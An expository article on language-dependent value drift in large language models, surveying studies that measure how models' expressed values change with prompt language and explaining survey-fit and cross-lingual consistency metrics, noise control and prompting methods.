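# Methods for controlling how a language model's expressed values change with the language of the prompt

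## What language-dependent value drift is, and the two goals of correcting it

Language-dependent value drift, or value drift, is a change in the values a large language model expresses when only the language of the prompt changes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from an enormous body of text, usually in many languages. People ask these chatbots questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether work should come before leisure or what a grown child owes a sick parent. The same model can answer one of these questions differently in English and in Chinese.

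Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked ChatGPT-4o to choose from a list the qualities that children should have. In English, the model listed tolerance and respect for other people first, followed by independence and perseverance. In Chinese, it listed good manners first, then independence, then diligence and hard work. Piper doubts that Chinese culture explains the difference, because the Chinese-made model DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when prompted in Chinese. Some differences that look cultural are chance variation between runs, which anyone measuring drift has to separate out first.

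"Values" here means a pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about a mind behind them. Similarly, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) claims that a model's measured political position changes with the language, but not that the model has political preferences.

### How much recent models drift

Most earlier multilingual tests relied on machine translation, so an answer could change because the translation had changed the question. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, avoided this by using human-translated questionnaires from the European Values Study, a long-running survey. They matched 142 of its questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and named the collection the Multilingual European Value Survey (MEVS). They gave ten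 of the questions to over thirty open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), then gave another fourteen to the seven that answered most consistently.

Labat and colleagues asked each question in 5,760 versions, combining eight languages, 120 orderings of the answer options, two kinds of option symbol and three ways of ending the prompt. For each feature, they computed its mutual information with the answer, which is the number of bits by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the answer. Averaged over the 24 questions, mutual information was 0.19 to 0.35 bits for language, depending on the model, and 0.21 to 0.26 bits for option order, which should not affect the answer. After a correction for there being 120 orderings and only eight languages, language had the higher mutual information in all seven models. Still, the models answered inconsistently, and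 even the most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions.

Drift also differed sharply between questions, which the averages don't show. In all eight languages, the most common answer from each of the seven models was to disagree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. On whether work should always come first, even if it means less spare time, knowing the language removed an average of 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the answer, out of a possible 1.58. The figure was 0.56 bits for whether people need a job to develop their talents, 0.43 for whether adult children must look after ailing parents, and 0.38 for whether having children is a duty to society. So drift in MEVS is mostly about work and family duty, and hardly about gender discrimination, same-sex parents or paying to prevent pollution. Labat and colleagues suspect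 that training for harmlessness covers the second group of topics but not the first. However, their models are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generation, and the languages are all European. The answers are also single letters read from the model's probabilities, which do not always match what a model writes at length.

A small test suggests that newer models drift too. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested two GPT models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) by asking them to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. The prompts were in four languages, and each average came from 20 samples. Under Arabic prompts, the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower, and those for Islam,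 Christianity and religion in general were generally higher. The spread of scores across languages averaged 6.9 points for Opus 4.6 and 6.0 for GPT-5.4, against 4.2 for each of the two smaller models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly everything 60 to 70 points, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. The author acknowledges that the translations are imperfect, that the test covered few topics, and that a single number is a crude summary of a judgment.

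People rarely ask a chatbot for a score out of 100, however. The largest source on ordinary use is *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which Anthropic, Claude's developer, published in July 2026. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had set Claude a subjective task, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude then labelled each of 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then extracted four axes from the values that tended to occur together. Language mattered most on the axis from warmth to rigor. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more affirmation and humour, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more correction and more requests for evidence. They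 showed the most caution in English and the most deference in Arabic.

The four axes together account for about 15% of the variation after statistical controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure does not measure how much language contributes. The Decoder also reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not rule out that some remained. The study is also limited because Hindi and Russian speakers on Claude.ai are different people asking different things, and statistical controls only approximate changing the language alone.

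Drift of this kind can change how models rank against each other. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, to five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and the other languages, depending on the language and the axis, though some of the swaps were between models that had scored close together in English.

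Other tests have found little drift. Piper paid human translators to translate 15 questions based on the World Values Survey into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language, and got very similar answers to most of them. Weeber and colleagues (2026), whose work Levy Yeyati and colleagues review, gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in five Western European languages and found negligible differences overall.

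These results conflict less than they seem to. Answers about gender equality stayed about the same across languages in MEVS, the LessWrong test and Piper's test, so a questionnaire that focuses on that topic will show little drift. Question format also matters, because agree-or-disagree questions can miss a shift of several points on a 100-point scale if the model stays on the same side. A third possible explanation comes from Piper, who saw in the chat window that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in English before answering in the user's language. If other recent models do the same, some drift may disappear without anyone correcting it.

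### Where drift comes from, and where a developer can intervene

The most obvious cause is the training text. Some languages have far more of it than others, and the kind of text also varies. For example, Anthropic notes that professional writing may be overrepresented in one language. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) examined seven values in 16 languages and three model families, and traced differences in how models represent value concepts to the unequal amount of text across languages.

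Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may add to the problem if it works better in languages with abundant data. On the first ten questions in MEVS, the effect of language was 0.015 bits for the raw version of Llama-3.1-70B and 0.244 bits for the post-trained version. This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that post-training created the difference, because the raw model's answers depended so heavily on the order of the options (0.93 bits) that a language effect would have had little room to show. Weeber and colleagues found evidence against uneven post-training as a cause. When they trained models on political preferences in English alone, the answers shifted almost uniformly in all five languages they tested.

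Translation is another possible cause, though it is a fault in the test more than in the model. A Spanish statement may be slightly stronger than its English original, and the model may be responding to that difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated their test with independent translations and found the same broad pattern, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts changed with the wording or questionnaire. These causes are generally hard to separate. According to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a personality questionnaire in several languages and could not tell the effect of language from that of training data, model design or how the chatbots read the translated items.

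Fortunately a developer can reduce drift without knowing its exact source. The methods fall into four families:

- Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. Cultural prompting tells it to answer as a person from a named country, and anthropological prompting tells it to reason about a respondent's background and viewpoint before it answers.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts or answers.
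- Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses so that it favours the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual form.
- Activation steering leaves the model's weights alone and adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to its internal states while it generates text.

### Survey fit and cross-lingual consistency

Each of these methods needs a target, and most researchers take theirs from the World Values Survey (WVS), which repeatedly surveys representative samples of people in many countries about their values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes it as likely the most comprehensive standardized resource for comparing a model's values with those of human populations. Researchers usually ask the model the survey's questions and compare its answers with those of respondents in a given country.

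Because the WVS has so many questions, researchers often condense the answers into the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Both countries and models can be plotted as points on the map. In a chart by Tao and colleagues that Piper reproduces, several ChatGPT models score high on both secular and self-expression values. The map is coarse, since two countries can share a point and still disagree about particular questions.

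A developer might want a correction to improve survey fit or cross-lingual consistency. Survey fit is how closely a model's answers match those that a named population gave in a representative survey. Cross-lingual consistency is how far the model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. The two goals conflict on any question where the populations that speak those languages disagree.

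Suppose speakers of language A average 3 on a ten-point item and speakers of language B average 8. The table shows how a model might answer.

| Answer in A | Answer in B | Gap between languages | Error against A's speakers | Error against B's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.25 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

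A model that answers 3 in one language and 8 in the other matches both populations exactly, but its answers differ by 5. Answering 5.5 in both languages removes that gap but leaves an error of 2.5 in each.

No cleverer choice of a single answer gets round this. Let the populations have mean answers μ₁ to μₖ, let μ̄ be the average of those means, and let the model give everyone the same answer a. The error for population i is a − μᵢ, which equals (a − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μᵢ). Square this and average over the populations. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations from an average sum to zero, and what remains is:

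mean squared error = (a − μ̄)² + variance of the population means

Only the first term depends on the model's answer a, and its minimum is zero, reached when a = μ̄. The mean squared error therefore cannot fall below the variance of the population means, which in the example is 2.5² = 6.25. The result also holds if larger populations are given more weight, as long as the average and the variance use the same weights.

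How much error this causes depends on the question. Where populations agree, the variance is close to zero and one answer can serve everybody. Closing only half the gap, as in the table's second row, causes a squared error of about 1.56, a quarter of the error from closing all of it.

The last two rows are probably closer to what happens in practice. A consistent model can sit at one end of the scale, so that it fits one population exactly and all the error falls on the other (a mean squared error of 12.5, twice the minimum). Piper's results follow this pattern. When the models answered at all, they typically agreed strongly in every language that people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else, whereas only 12% of WVS respondents agree strongly. A model can also drift without fitting either population, as in the row with answers of 8 and 3. Moving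 that model to 5.5 in both languages would remove the gap and halve the error. The two goals conflict only once a model already fits its populations fairly well, so drift alone is no reason to think it benefits anyone.

### Why the language of the prompt is a poor guide to the population

The example assumed that each language belongs to one population, which is seldom true of the large languages. Arabic is the language of Morocco and of Iraq, Spanish of Spain and of Bolivia, and people write to chatbots in English from Lagos, Delhi and Dallas. To study how well a model represents a country's values, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) therefore used languages largely unique to one surveyed country, such as Indonesian, Burmese and Amharic, because values may vary widely among speakers of a shared language like Spanish. A single country can also have several languages, and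 WVS interviewers polled some countries in more than one.

The inequality above also applies within a single language. If two Spanish-speaking countries have means of 4 and 7, a single Spanish answer misses them by at least 1.5 on average, however well the model is tuned for Spanish. A model whose answers follow the language will also answer a Moroccan differently when she writes in French one day and Arabic the next, even though her opinions have not changed.

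This suggests a combined goal in which answers depend on a stated country but not on the prompt language. In the worked example, such a model would answer 3 for population A and 8 for population B, whether the prompt was in A's language or B's. Fit would then be perfect, and the gap between languages would be zero. This is consistent with the derivation, which concerned a model that could give only one answer.

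Existing models seem to be far from this, and some do the opposite. Helwe and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models a machine-translated Political Compass in 33 languages and also told them to answer as citizens of various countries. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language spread the models' positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality. Some of that may be translation error, but a model that met the combined goal would shift more with nationality than with language.

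The combined goal also doesn't specify how the model should answer users who never name a country, and most users never do. The model still needs a default answer for them. Someone has to choose that default, and the inequality applies to it in full.

### Whether any variation is desirable

The simplest argument for letting values vary by language is that a model with one set of values for everyone has some particular group's values, in practice those that dominate modern English text. Some researchers treat this as a bias to correct. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) ask whether using a model in many languages preserves the diversity of moral judgments found in surveys. A more modest argument is that conversational norms differ between languages, so a reply that is properly frank in one may be rude in another. Anthropic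 mentions such norms as a possible reason for the differences it found, and leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

Piper takes the opposite view. She thinks a model is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and she sees no reason to build a sexist model for people who would prefer one. She also values a shared reality in which people everywhere get much the same reply. Levy Yeyati and colleagues make an argument about accountability that readers can accept without sharing Piper's confidence about which answers are right. Users who read only Spanish cannot see what the same product tells people in English, so they cannot complain about a difference or stop using the product because of it.

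A natural compromise is to fix the content and let the delivery vary. In a survey for *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), the most common theme among the written comments was that medical content should stay the same across languages, while its communication may adapt to the reader. Only 44 of the 348 respondents left a relevant comment, and medicine is an easier case than morals because it usually has facts to hold constant. Differences in delivery can also do harm, as when Anthropic imagines a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each ask Claude to assess the same business plan and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

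The argument from diversity is strongest when the user wants to know what people in a particular country think. In that case, an answer is accurate if it matches the country's survey responses, and naming the country achieves this better than guessing it from the language. When a user wants advice and has not named a country, changing the values with the language is much harder to defend, because the user did not ask for it, probably cannot detect it, and may not belong to the population the model is imitating.

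## Measuring the drift before correcting it

A model's answers change when someone reorders the options, rewords the question or simply asks again. On a short questionnaire, any of these changes can pass for an effect of language. A developer who doesn't measure carefully may therefore correct a drift that was never there, or credit a method with removing one. The usual procedure has five steps:

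1. Choose survey questions on which the populations of interest disagree.
2. Obtain human translations, preferably the survey's own.
3. Write several wordings of each question and vary the order of the answers.
4. Sample several answers to every version.
5. Compute survey fit and cross-lingual consistency as two separate numbers.

Because the two goals can conflict, a single combined score could hide a loss in one of them.

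### A survey design for Egypt and the United States

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) carried out most of these steps with 30 questions from the 2017–2021 wave of the WVS, covering trust in institutions, social attitudes, politics, security, religion and migration. They paired survey respondents in Egypt with respondents in the United States who matched them in sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 people per country. Each prompt described one of these people, including their region, and told the model to answer from that person's perspective.

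The researchers asked each question in four wordings, in English and in Arabic. They sampled five answers to each wording and kept the most common one. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was 0.7. They collected 181,800 sampled answers per model for each country and prompt language. The four models were GPT-3.5, the mainly English LLaMA-2-Chat, the multilingual mT0-XXL, and AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English text.

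AlKhamissi and colleagues dropped a question for a matched pair whenever both people had given the same answer, because it could not show which of them the model resembled. This rule matters when comparing studies. Under English prompts, it lowered GPT-3.5's fit to the Egyptian respondents from 52.7% to 47.1% on the more lenient of the study's two scores, while its fit to the Americans changed by less than a percentage point.

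Every prompt names a country, so the design measures how well a model can answer as the respondent described. A developer who wants to measure the default answers users get without naming a country needs a second run without the descriptions.

### Choosing and translating the questions

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write the questions from short descriptions. Some came out garbled. The WVS asks people which groups they would not want as neighbours, and interviewers record each group as "mentioned" or "not mentioned". One ChatGPT version asks whether neighbours of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood". Nobody can answer that sensibly, and a translator who tries to repair it will produce a different question in the other language.

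Even a fluent paraphrase can make a survey question less reliable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) at first asked about "the role of God" because one model kept refusing the survey's original question about how important God is. The paraphrase made this the least reliable of their ten questions. Restoring the original wording reduced the question's noise, relative to the differences between models, by about a third.

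Some rewording of survey questions is hard to avoid, because models tend to refuse questions about their own health or income. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* describes a reasonable compromise, which was to drop the most personal questions and change phrases such as "your life" to "human life", leaving 143 questions. Native speakers then corrected machine translations into German and Czech against the official WVS versions. This keeps the questions close to the ones human respondents heard, so that the model's fit to the survey is meaningful.

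Refusals should be recorded separately from answers. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt, and a small AceGPT model refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries, so dropping them makes a model look less distinctive than it is. Recording refusals as midpoint answers is worse, because a model that always refuses a question then appears to have a perfectly stable opinion on it. Only a count of refusals will show that a model answers a question in English but refuses it in Hindi, which is also a change in behaviour with the language.

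The questions also have to cover every topic the developer wants to make claims about. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) grouped 65 countries by six scales of national culture, such as individualism and attitude to uncertainty. When they used only one or two of the scales, the groupings matched the full grouping little better than chance, for both human and model answers. A developer can therefore infer little about drift on work or family duty from a test about religion.

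### Varying the order and sampling the answers

Many models favour particular option labels regardless of the options' content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews this problem and cites a test of 1,000 questions with balanced answers, in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The standard remedy is to rotate the options until each has appeared in every position, which takes four versions for a four-option question. Rotating a rating scale would put its points out of order, but a researcher can present the scale in ascending order in half of the prompts and descending order in the rest.

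With a fixed budget, extra wordings and orderings are usually more useful than extra repeats. Repeating a prompt averages out sampling randomness but not the influence of its wording, which is the same in every repeat. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Repeated sampling is still necessary to estimate a distribution of answers. Libovický needed about 100 samples before the average squared distance between a model and a population stabilized, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Some had instead used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can change the conclusion. When Mistral 7B reasoned step by step before answering, its mean squared distance from American respondents,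 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The first figure is nearer to the distance between Americans and Britons (0.009), while the second is well above the distance between Germans and Iranians (0.069).

### Scoring survey fit

AlKhamissi and colleagues use two scores. The hard score is the share of cases in which the model chooses the same option as the respondent:

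hard score = mean of 1(ŷ = y)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the respondent's, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The mean runs over all questions and people. The soft score gives partial credit for near misses when a question has k ordered options:

soft score = mean of [1 − |ŷ − y| / (k − 1)]

If the options have no order, or the respondent said "don't know", the model's answer is scored only as right or wrong. On an ordered ten-option question where the model answers 4 and the respondent answered 7, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 3/9 = 0.667.

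Partial credit inflates soft scores. On a question with answers from 1 to 10, a program that always answers 5 is never more than five steps from any respondent's answer, so it cannot score below 1 − 5/9 = 0.444. If the respondents spread evenly over the ten options, it averages 0.722. A soft score near 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without comparing it to the score of a constant answer. The right constant is the median survey answer, since no other constant scores higher.

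AlKhamissi and colleagues' soft scores range from 44.7% to 66.0%, and their tables compare the models with each other but not with a fixed answer. Their questions mix ordered and unordered options, so the figures above don't apply directly to them, but some of these models may well have done worse than a fixed answer would. Models also behave rather like a program that always gives the same answer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for every country were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural scale.

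Another approach compares whole distributions. Let P be the distribution of the model's answers over the options, Q the distribution in the survey, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is:

JS distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)]

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The next table compares the measures on a ten-option question, again with respondents spread evenly over the options.

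| How the answers arise | Hard score | Soft score | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.10 | 0.722 | 0.87 |
| At random, all options equally likely | 0.10 | 0.633 | 0 |
| Exactly as each respondent answered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program that always answers 5 gets a better soft score than the random one but a much worse Jensen-Shannon distance, though neither program has any information about the respondents. A developer who reports only one of these measures can therefore reward a model for hedging or for guessing. The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out. A model that always answers 4 is at distance 1 both from a population that always answers 5 and from one that always answers 10.

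Distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map summarises ten questions at once. Nguyen and Ahmad, following Tao and colleagues, standardised the average answers of 88 countries and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions along which the countries differ most. They rescaled the first two components to match the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

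The same formulas convert a model's answers into a position (x, y), and the model's distance from a country c at (x_c, y_c) is √[(x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²]. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), 0.45 units from the average position of (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues found for GPT models. If a model refuses any of the ten questions, its position can't be calculated.

All of these measures can miss correlations between answers. People who want religion to play a larger part in society also tend to hold certain views about mothers and work, and a model can match the average on both questions without reproducing the link. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions and measured the distance between the model's table of correlations and the human one. The tables for pairs of countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Mistral 7B's table was 1.62 from the American one,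 in the same setup that had given it the very low squared distance of 0.022. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes a related risk, that a model may match a group's average by giving every member the same typical answer.

### Scoring consistency across languages

The simplest measure of drift is the spread of scores across languages. If s₁ to s_L are a model's average answers to one question in L languages, then:

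spread = largest s − smallest s

If a model's average answers to a question in three languages are 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2, the spread is 1.2. Some studies instead report the standard deviation of these averages, which depends less on a single odd language. Either measure should be calculated for each question before averaging over questions. Otherwise, a shift of two points towards religion on one question and a shift of two points away from it on another would cancel out.

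For questions without ordered options, the formula AlKhamissi and colleagues used to measure consistency across wordings can also measure it across languages. If a model answers a question in N versions and its most common answer occurs n times, its consistency is (n − 1)/(N − 1). Three matching answers out of four give 0.667, and four different answers give 0. Across four wordings in the same language, GPT-3.5's consistency averaged 84% in English and 81% in Arabic, while AceGPT-Chat's averaged 62% and 67%. We should expect consistency across languages to be no higher than these figures, because a model whose answers vary within English will also appear to disagree with its Arabic answers.

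### Separating drift from noise

Suppose a developer asks a question in five wordings per language, and the answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the average in one language is 1.0/√5 = 0.45. For the difference between two languages it is:

standard error = √(1.0²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.63

If the two averages differ by 0.8, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and a model with no drift would often produce a gap that large. With so few wordings, the gap would have to reach about 1.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developer would need about 14 wordings in each language to establish a gap of 0.8.

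The developer needs fewer wordings if each one in one language is a translation of one in the other. Subtracting within each pair then cancels out whatever makes a wording unusual in both languages. If answers to paired wordings correlate at 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.63, and five pairs bring the standard error down to 0.28. The same gap of 0.8 is then just large enough to count as evidence.

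Sampling more answers to the same five wordings is a poor substitute for adding wordings, because answers to the same wording tend to be correlated. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per wording and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording. With 20 answers to each of five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as ten independent ones. A researcher who treats them as 100 independent answers will often report drift that isn't there.

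The spread also grows with the number of languages, even when there is no drift. With a standard error of 0.45 per language, chance alone produces an average spread of about 0.5 for two languages, 1.3 for eight and 1.7 for twenty. A fair test shuffles the language labels many times, recomputes the spread each time, and checks whether the real spread is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

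### Self-consistency and language ability

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) shows how much noise can matter in practice. The researchers prompted three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Each prompt asked the model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic and to write out their replies. No prompt named a country, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant. GPT-3.5 labelled each reply as for or against the topic. The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the share of imagined people in favour of each topic with the share of real people in favour.

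Self-consistency was measured by correlating a model's results on the same topics across repeated prompts. Human survey data resampled in the same way gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. All the models scored lower, particularly outside English. Self-consistency was the strongest predictor of how well a model's results fit the survey data, with a regression coefficient of 0.62.

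Some relationship between self-consistency and fit is bound to appear, because noise weakens any correlation. Suppose a model's results would correlate at 0.6 with a population's if they were free of noise, but the model's self-consistency is 0.4. Even with a perfect survey, the measured correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.4 = 0.38. The best fit Rystrøm and colleagues observed was around 0.4. Steadier answers alone might therefore raise measured fit without any change in the values expressed, so anyone testing a correction should report self-consistency before and after it.

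Models with better language ability did not reliably have better survey fit. Among the Gemma models, survey fit rose with multilingual benchmark scores in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive in English, negative in Dutch and not significant in Danish or Portuguese. These slopes are fragile because each family has only three models, but they are enough to rule out using fluency as a proxy for survey fit. Changing the prompt language also did not reliably move the models away from American values. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch, though none showed this bias in Portuguese.

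### Whether survey scores measure anything stable

Khan and colleagues doubt that models have stable cultural values to measure. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only whether the options ran up or down the scale, and whether the model replied with a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

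Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by other researchers that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o appeared to prefer some countries' people to others' on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added a midpoint. They also prompted models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models' answers were on average six times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically optimised prompt, they were still almost twice as far.

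Nguyen and Ahmad followed up by asking which models and questions were unreliable. For each pair of a model and a question, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator adds the standard deviation across repeated samples to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt. Its denominator is the standard deviation between the average answers of the 12 models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, which largely supports Khan and colleagues. However, the results varied widely by model. The ratio exceeded 1 on nine of ten questions for the small model Yi-6B, six for GPT-4o, two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.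 All of the prompts were in English, but a developer could adapt the ratio to drift by putting the standard deviation between languages in the denominator.

GYROval offers a partial defence of such tests. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible choices, and also gave eleven of the models the same scenarios in Russian. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale with the role, topic, language and temperature, but the models stayed in much the same order. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to rank models, but it doesn't help much with drift, which is a shift in the scores themselves. If every model became equally more traditional in Russian, the ranking would stay the same even though every model had drifted.

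A better answer to Khan and colleagues is that measuring drift requires only a difference between languages. If reversing the options moves the answers by the same amount in English and in Arabic, the effect cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. It doesn't cancel if the model favours the first option more strongly in Arabic, so each language needs to be tested with the full set of wordings and orderings. Nor does it cancel when measuring survey fit, which compares the model with people who saw one particular format. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make these evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the preferred result.

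Even a stable score may not predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites Shen and colleagues, who elicited values in three ways and found that the results correlated only weakly with the models' behaviour in realistic scenarios.

### Judging values in a text

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Value, a benchmark that tests how well a model judges the values in a given answer. It contains 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages. Native speakers judged whether each answer's values were appropriate, using a checklist that covers faults such as one-sidedness, invented facts and insulting labels, and the model has to reproduce their judgments. X-Value doesn't measure drift, because a model can do this well in every language and still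 give different advice in each when a user asks for its own view.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models. Ten leading models matched the labels 69% to 76% of the time when the prompt gave only a short definition of appropriate values, and 74% to 83% of the time when it gave the full checklist. Accuracy varied widely by language. With the short definition, GPT-5.2 ranged from 57% in Chinese to 83% in Spanish. With the checklist, its accuracy was highest in Chinese, at 79%, and fell to 68% in Spanish. Some of this variation may come from the questions, which the researchers collected separately in each language instead of translating one set.

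These results matter when a model labels the texts used to measure drift, as GPT-3.5 did for Rystrøm and colleagues and Claude did in Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations. If the labelling model is stricter in Chinese than in Spanish, it will label texts in the two languages differently even when they express the same values. A developer can check for this by having the model label the same texts in translation and comparing a sample of its labels with those of native speakers.

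## Changing the prompt language or naming a country in the prompt

The two easiest ways to change a model's expressed values are to ask the question in the target population's language and to name a country in the prompt (cultural prompting). A prompt in any language can name a country, so the two methods can be combined.

Prompting in a population's language improves survey fit only if it moves the model's answers toward that population's answers. Naming a country could instead remove drift between languages, provided the model gives the same answer for Egypt, for example, in Arabic as in English. Most studies measure only survey fit, so there is much less evidence about drift.

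### Matching the language to the population

AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the models to match Egyptians better when prompted in Arabic and Americans better when prompted in English. The table gives the models' soft scores, in percent. All four models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

| Model | Egypt, English prompts | Egypt, Arabic prompts | US, English prompts | US, Arabic prompts |
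|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat behaved as expected for both countries. Arabic prompts raised GPT-3.5's fit to the Egyptians from 47.08 to 50.15, and the gain came from questions about social values, political interest and security. Arabic prompts lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's fit from 47.95 to 44.67. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2-Chat was trained on too little Arabic text to learn much about Egyptian culture. AceGPT-Chat's result supports this explanation, because further training that included Arabic text turned the loss into a gain of 3.34 points. However, that training probably also improved the model's comprehension of Arabic, so LLaMA-2-Chat's lower score may have come from poor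 comprehension of the questions rather than a lack of information about Egypt.

The multilingual mT0-XXL matched the Americans 4.55 points better when prompted in Arabic than in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a model of fixed size to do worse in each language as it covers more of them. That could explain a low score in English, but not why the model matched Americans better in Arabic.

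Even where Arabic helped, the effect was small. Prompted in Arabic, GPT-3.5 was still 13.6 points closer to the Americans than to the Egyptians. Every prompt also described the respondent, so the three-point gain is what Arabic adds to that description. When Rystrøm and colleagues made language the only clue to the country, it did not reliably move models away from American values. AlKhamissi and colleagues used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians don't speak in daily life, and they expect Egyptian dialect to work better in a model with enough training on it.

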